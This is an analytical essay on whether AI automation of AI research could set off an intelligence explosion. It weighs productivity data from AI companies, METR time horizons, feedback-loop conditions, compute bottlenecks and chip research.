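The share of AI research tasks done by AI has clearly risen. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. AI also completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% in March. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic's researchers sorted this work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. They published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

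OpenAI's researchers have also come to use AI much more. The software developer Willison (2026) reproduced a chart from the company showing the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. At $600 a day, a year of 250 working days would come to $150,000, as much as many engineers earn. Spending shows how much the researchers use AI, but not how much they get from it.

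Gains look smaller on measures that are closer to finished research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of these measures. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a survey by Anthropic, its staff estimated their own productivity gain at about fourfold. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated theirs at 1.4 to 2 times.

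Even those figures may be too high, because people judge their own speed badly. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. AI systems have improved a lot since then, but the surveys still rely on self-assessment.

Researchers can produce much more code while their research speeds up only modestly. Suppose a researcher spends half of a 100-hour project writing code, and AI makes that half eight times faster. The project still takes about 56 hours, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. The rest of the job may also be harder to automate. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

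Staff time is also only one input to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a leading model, and computing makes up most of the rest. If an input's elasticity is about equal to its share of the budget, as in the earlier estimate for Intel's computers, quadrupling what staff get done multiplies total research output by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

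### Whether AI progress has sped up

METR tracks AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of task they complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In the figures Tadepalli uses, the time horizon doubled every 196 days on average between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards. This speed-up began before AI did much of the research, and companies were also adding other inputs very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that each year, staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold.

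In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. That counts against the largest claims, but it does not rule out a smaller speed-up, such as 1.6 times.

Algorithmic efficiency gives a rough check on the fourfold figure. The computing needed to train a model to a given level falls by two-thirds each year, so efficiency triples. If AI had made all AI research four times as productive and the problems had not become harder, efficiency would now triple every three months, or grow 81-fold a year. The highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is tenfold a year, and it covers more kinds of improvement than the threefold estimate. A fourfold speed-up of all research therefore looks unlikely, although outsiders know little about how much computing went into the models released since 2024.

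The pace of progress alone doesn't show whether AI is driving it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case. His version compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder it makes the next improvement. When the number is above 1, small improvements lead to larger ones. Hiring more people or buying more chips can make progress very fast without changing this number, and when it is only just above 1, improvements build on each other so slowly at first that the result looks like ordinary progress.

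### Why the loop does not yet sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(returns to research) × (research productivity gained per index point) × (index points gained from efficiency) > 1

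The returns to research are estimated at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, which is equivalent to about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Each extra point must therefore raise the productivity of AI research by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point has raised productivity by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point raised it by about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Meeting the condition would have required a roughly tenfold rise. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. The gains in METR's survey would imply an increase of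 only 2 to 4% per point.

The gap between 9% and 15% is uncertain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the requirement drops to about 7%, which the fourfold figure would satisfy. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in inputs would lower the estimated returns and raise the requirement again.

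Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising, because more capable systems can do more of the work. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, since the evidence for each possible bottleneck was not overwhelming. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, likewise think the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues instead that companies will get more repetition and waste as they add agents and computing, so progress will look more linear than exponential.

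### When experiments need scarce computing

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the other 90% to experiments. A researcher who thinks 50 times faster but shares the same chips has a fiftieth as much computing for each hour of thought. That researcher could design better experiments, but might spend most of the extra time waiting for results.

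In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland imagined three companies to try to judge how much fast researchers would still achieve. The companies use the same total computing, measured in Nvidia's H100 chips, but have very different amounts of time and staff.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
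| Researchers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability of researchers | typical of a leading AI company | mixed | equal to the world's best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people, so they experience its 50 years in one calendar year. In each year they experience, 10 million chips do only as much work as 200,000 would do in a calendar year.

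Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. They argue that if having fewer, slower researchers would hold a company back that much, having more, faster ones should speed it up by at least as much. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. Anyone who expects only a small speed-up has to explain why extra thinking would stop being useful at about the speed of a human brain.

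Greenblatt and Lifland discuss one possible explanation, which is that cutting an input can reduce output far more than increasing it by the same factor raises output. For example, a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the crop, but a hundred times the usual water hardly helps. Suppose thought and experiments are equally important in AI research and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 0.5. If the amount of experiments stays fixed, cutting the amount of thought to a tenth reduces research output to 18% of its old level. Increasing thought tenfold raises output only 1.8 times, and no amount of thought can more than double it. SlowCorp could therefore do as badly as Greenblatt and Lifland expect even if AutomatedCorp does much less well than they expect.

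Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that the balance is so delicate, because AI research used more than ten million times as much computing in 2025 as in 2013, and researchers kept finding good uses for it. But those researchers had years to adapt their methods. SlowCorp works in a field where a single large training run takes longer than the week it has, so some of its difficulty comes from the sudden change and not from a lack of thinking. AutomatedCorp's researchers would have 50 subjective years to develop methods that suit their shortage of chips.

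Historical data on staff and computing have not settled the question. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four AI companies changed their mix of the two as computing became cheaper relative to wages. The companies bought far more computing per employee. This version of the analysis gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which suggests that each can replace the other fairly easily.

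Their other version counts experiments instead of raw computing. As the largest models grew, experiments close to their size became more expensive relative to wages, but companies still spent a growing share of their money on them. That suggests companies can't do without these experiments, and it produces the σ of about 0 that supports the case for a computing bottleneck. The exact estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

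Both versions use only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing most of the companies used for research. They assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs that year. A wrong ratio would have little effect on the results if it stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

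Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests a way around the shortage, since better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the compute that experiments need. This works if small experiments remain informative. If experiments must stay close to the size of the largest models, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and for those models in the same proportion. The company would probably use the freed compute to train a more ambitious model, and could still run only the same number of experiments near that size.

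Some improvements also help only large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency has grown about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If that pattern is unavoidable, automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would eventually run out of improvements they could use. But companies may have found ideas suited to large models because those were the models they planned to build, and they could look for other kinds of ideas if chips became scarce.

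### Efficiency and the range of tasks

Tadepalli's distinction between AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do also matters while automation is only partial. The next table uses his model, in which greater efficiency means more AI labour from the same chips, and again sets σ to 0.61. It shows how much research a fixed human staff would do with AI's help, as a multiple of what they would do without it.

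| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to the staff | 10 times the staff | 100 times the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 11 | 68 |

Making AI a hundred times more efficient barely speeds up research if it can do only 20% of the tasks. Raising the share of tasks it can do from 50% to 90% doesn't speed up research at all if AI supplies only as much labour as the staff, because the same computing power has to cover more work. At today's levels of automation, a company could therefore see a large rise in either AI's efficiency or the range of tasks it can do, with almost no change in the pace of its research.

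Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the range of tasks AI can do is growing. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, and that research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The assumptions probably make automation look too easy, since some short tasks, such as choosing which result to trust, may be automated later than some long ones.

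Even so, his results depend more on efficiency than on the range of tasks. Efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80% of his simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth became explosive, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. The simulations leave out the computing that experiments need, so they don't test the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu were trying to measure.

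Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty's 2026 model predicts a shorter burst of progress. They compare research to picking apples, where AI labour is plentiful but can reach only a certain height. AI quickly strips the lower branches, and progress then slows until a more capable system can reach higher.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar "growth spurt" when AI can improve only part of a system. If that part accounts for half the computing cost, making it infinitely efficient would only double the efficiency of the whole. They also distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. AI research could speed up for a while if systems became much better at optimising code but not much better at anything else.

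### What carries over to chips

Chip research has historically had much higher returns than AI software research, with Chan and colleagues citing estimates of r of about 5 for chips and between 1.2 and 1.9 for software. They calculate that, with the software values and no other bottlenecks, fully automated AI research would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

Suppose better chips raise AI capability as much as an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency does. Cunningham and colleagues' condition would then be easier to meet with higher returns. With r at 5 instead of 1, each point on the index would have to make hardware research only about 3% more productive, instead of 15%. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, 3% per point compounds to a 1.6-fold rise in productivity.

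No one has measured whether hardware research gained that much, but it seems unlikely because AI has probably saved weeks rather than months on a new chip. The gains of Anthropic's programmers are a poor guide to those of process engineers, who spend much of their time on physical experiments. A speed-up limited to narrow, easily checked tasks would help chip designers more than process engineers. An r of 5 may also be too high here, since AI would do only the thinking.

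Test wafers limit chip research much as computing limits AI research, but waiting is a bigger problem for chips. In Burtsev's model, an improvement can grow in each development cycle by at most a factor equal to the reproduction number, however fast the research goes. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a new AI model every three months, the effect of an improvement could grow about fivefold in a year. With a three-year cycle for chips, it could grow by only 50% in three years.

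Chip research is also spread across many companies, so it is easier to miss a feedback loop by studying only one. Burtsev shows that improvements passing between organisations can amplify one another even if each organisation's own reproduction number is below 1. Suppose a chip designer and a manufacturer each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so the industry's progress would feed on itself.
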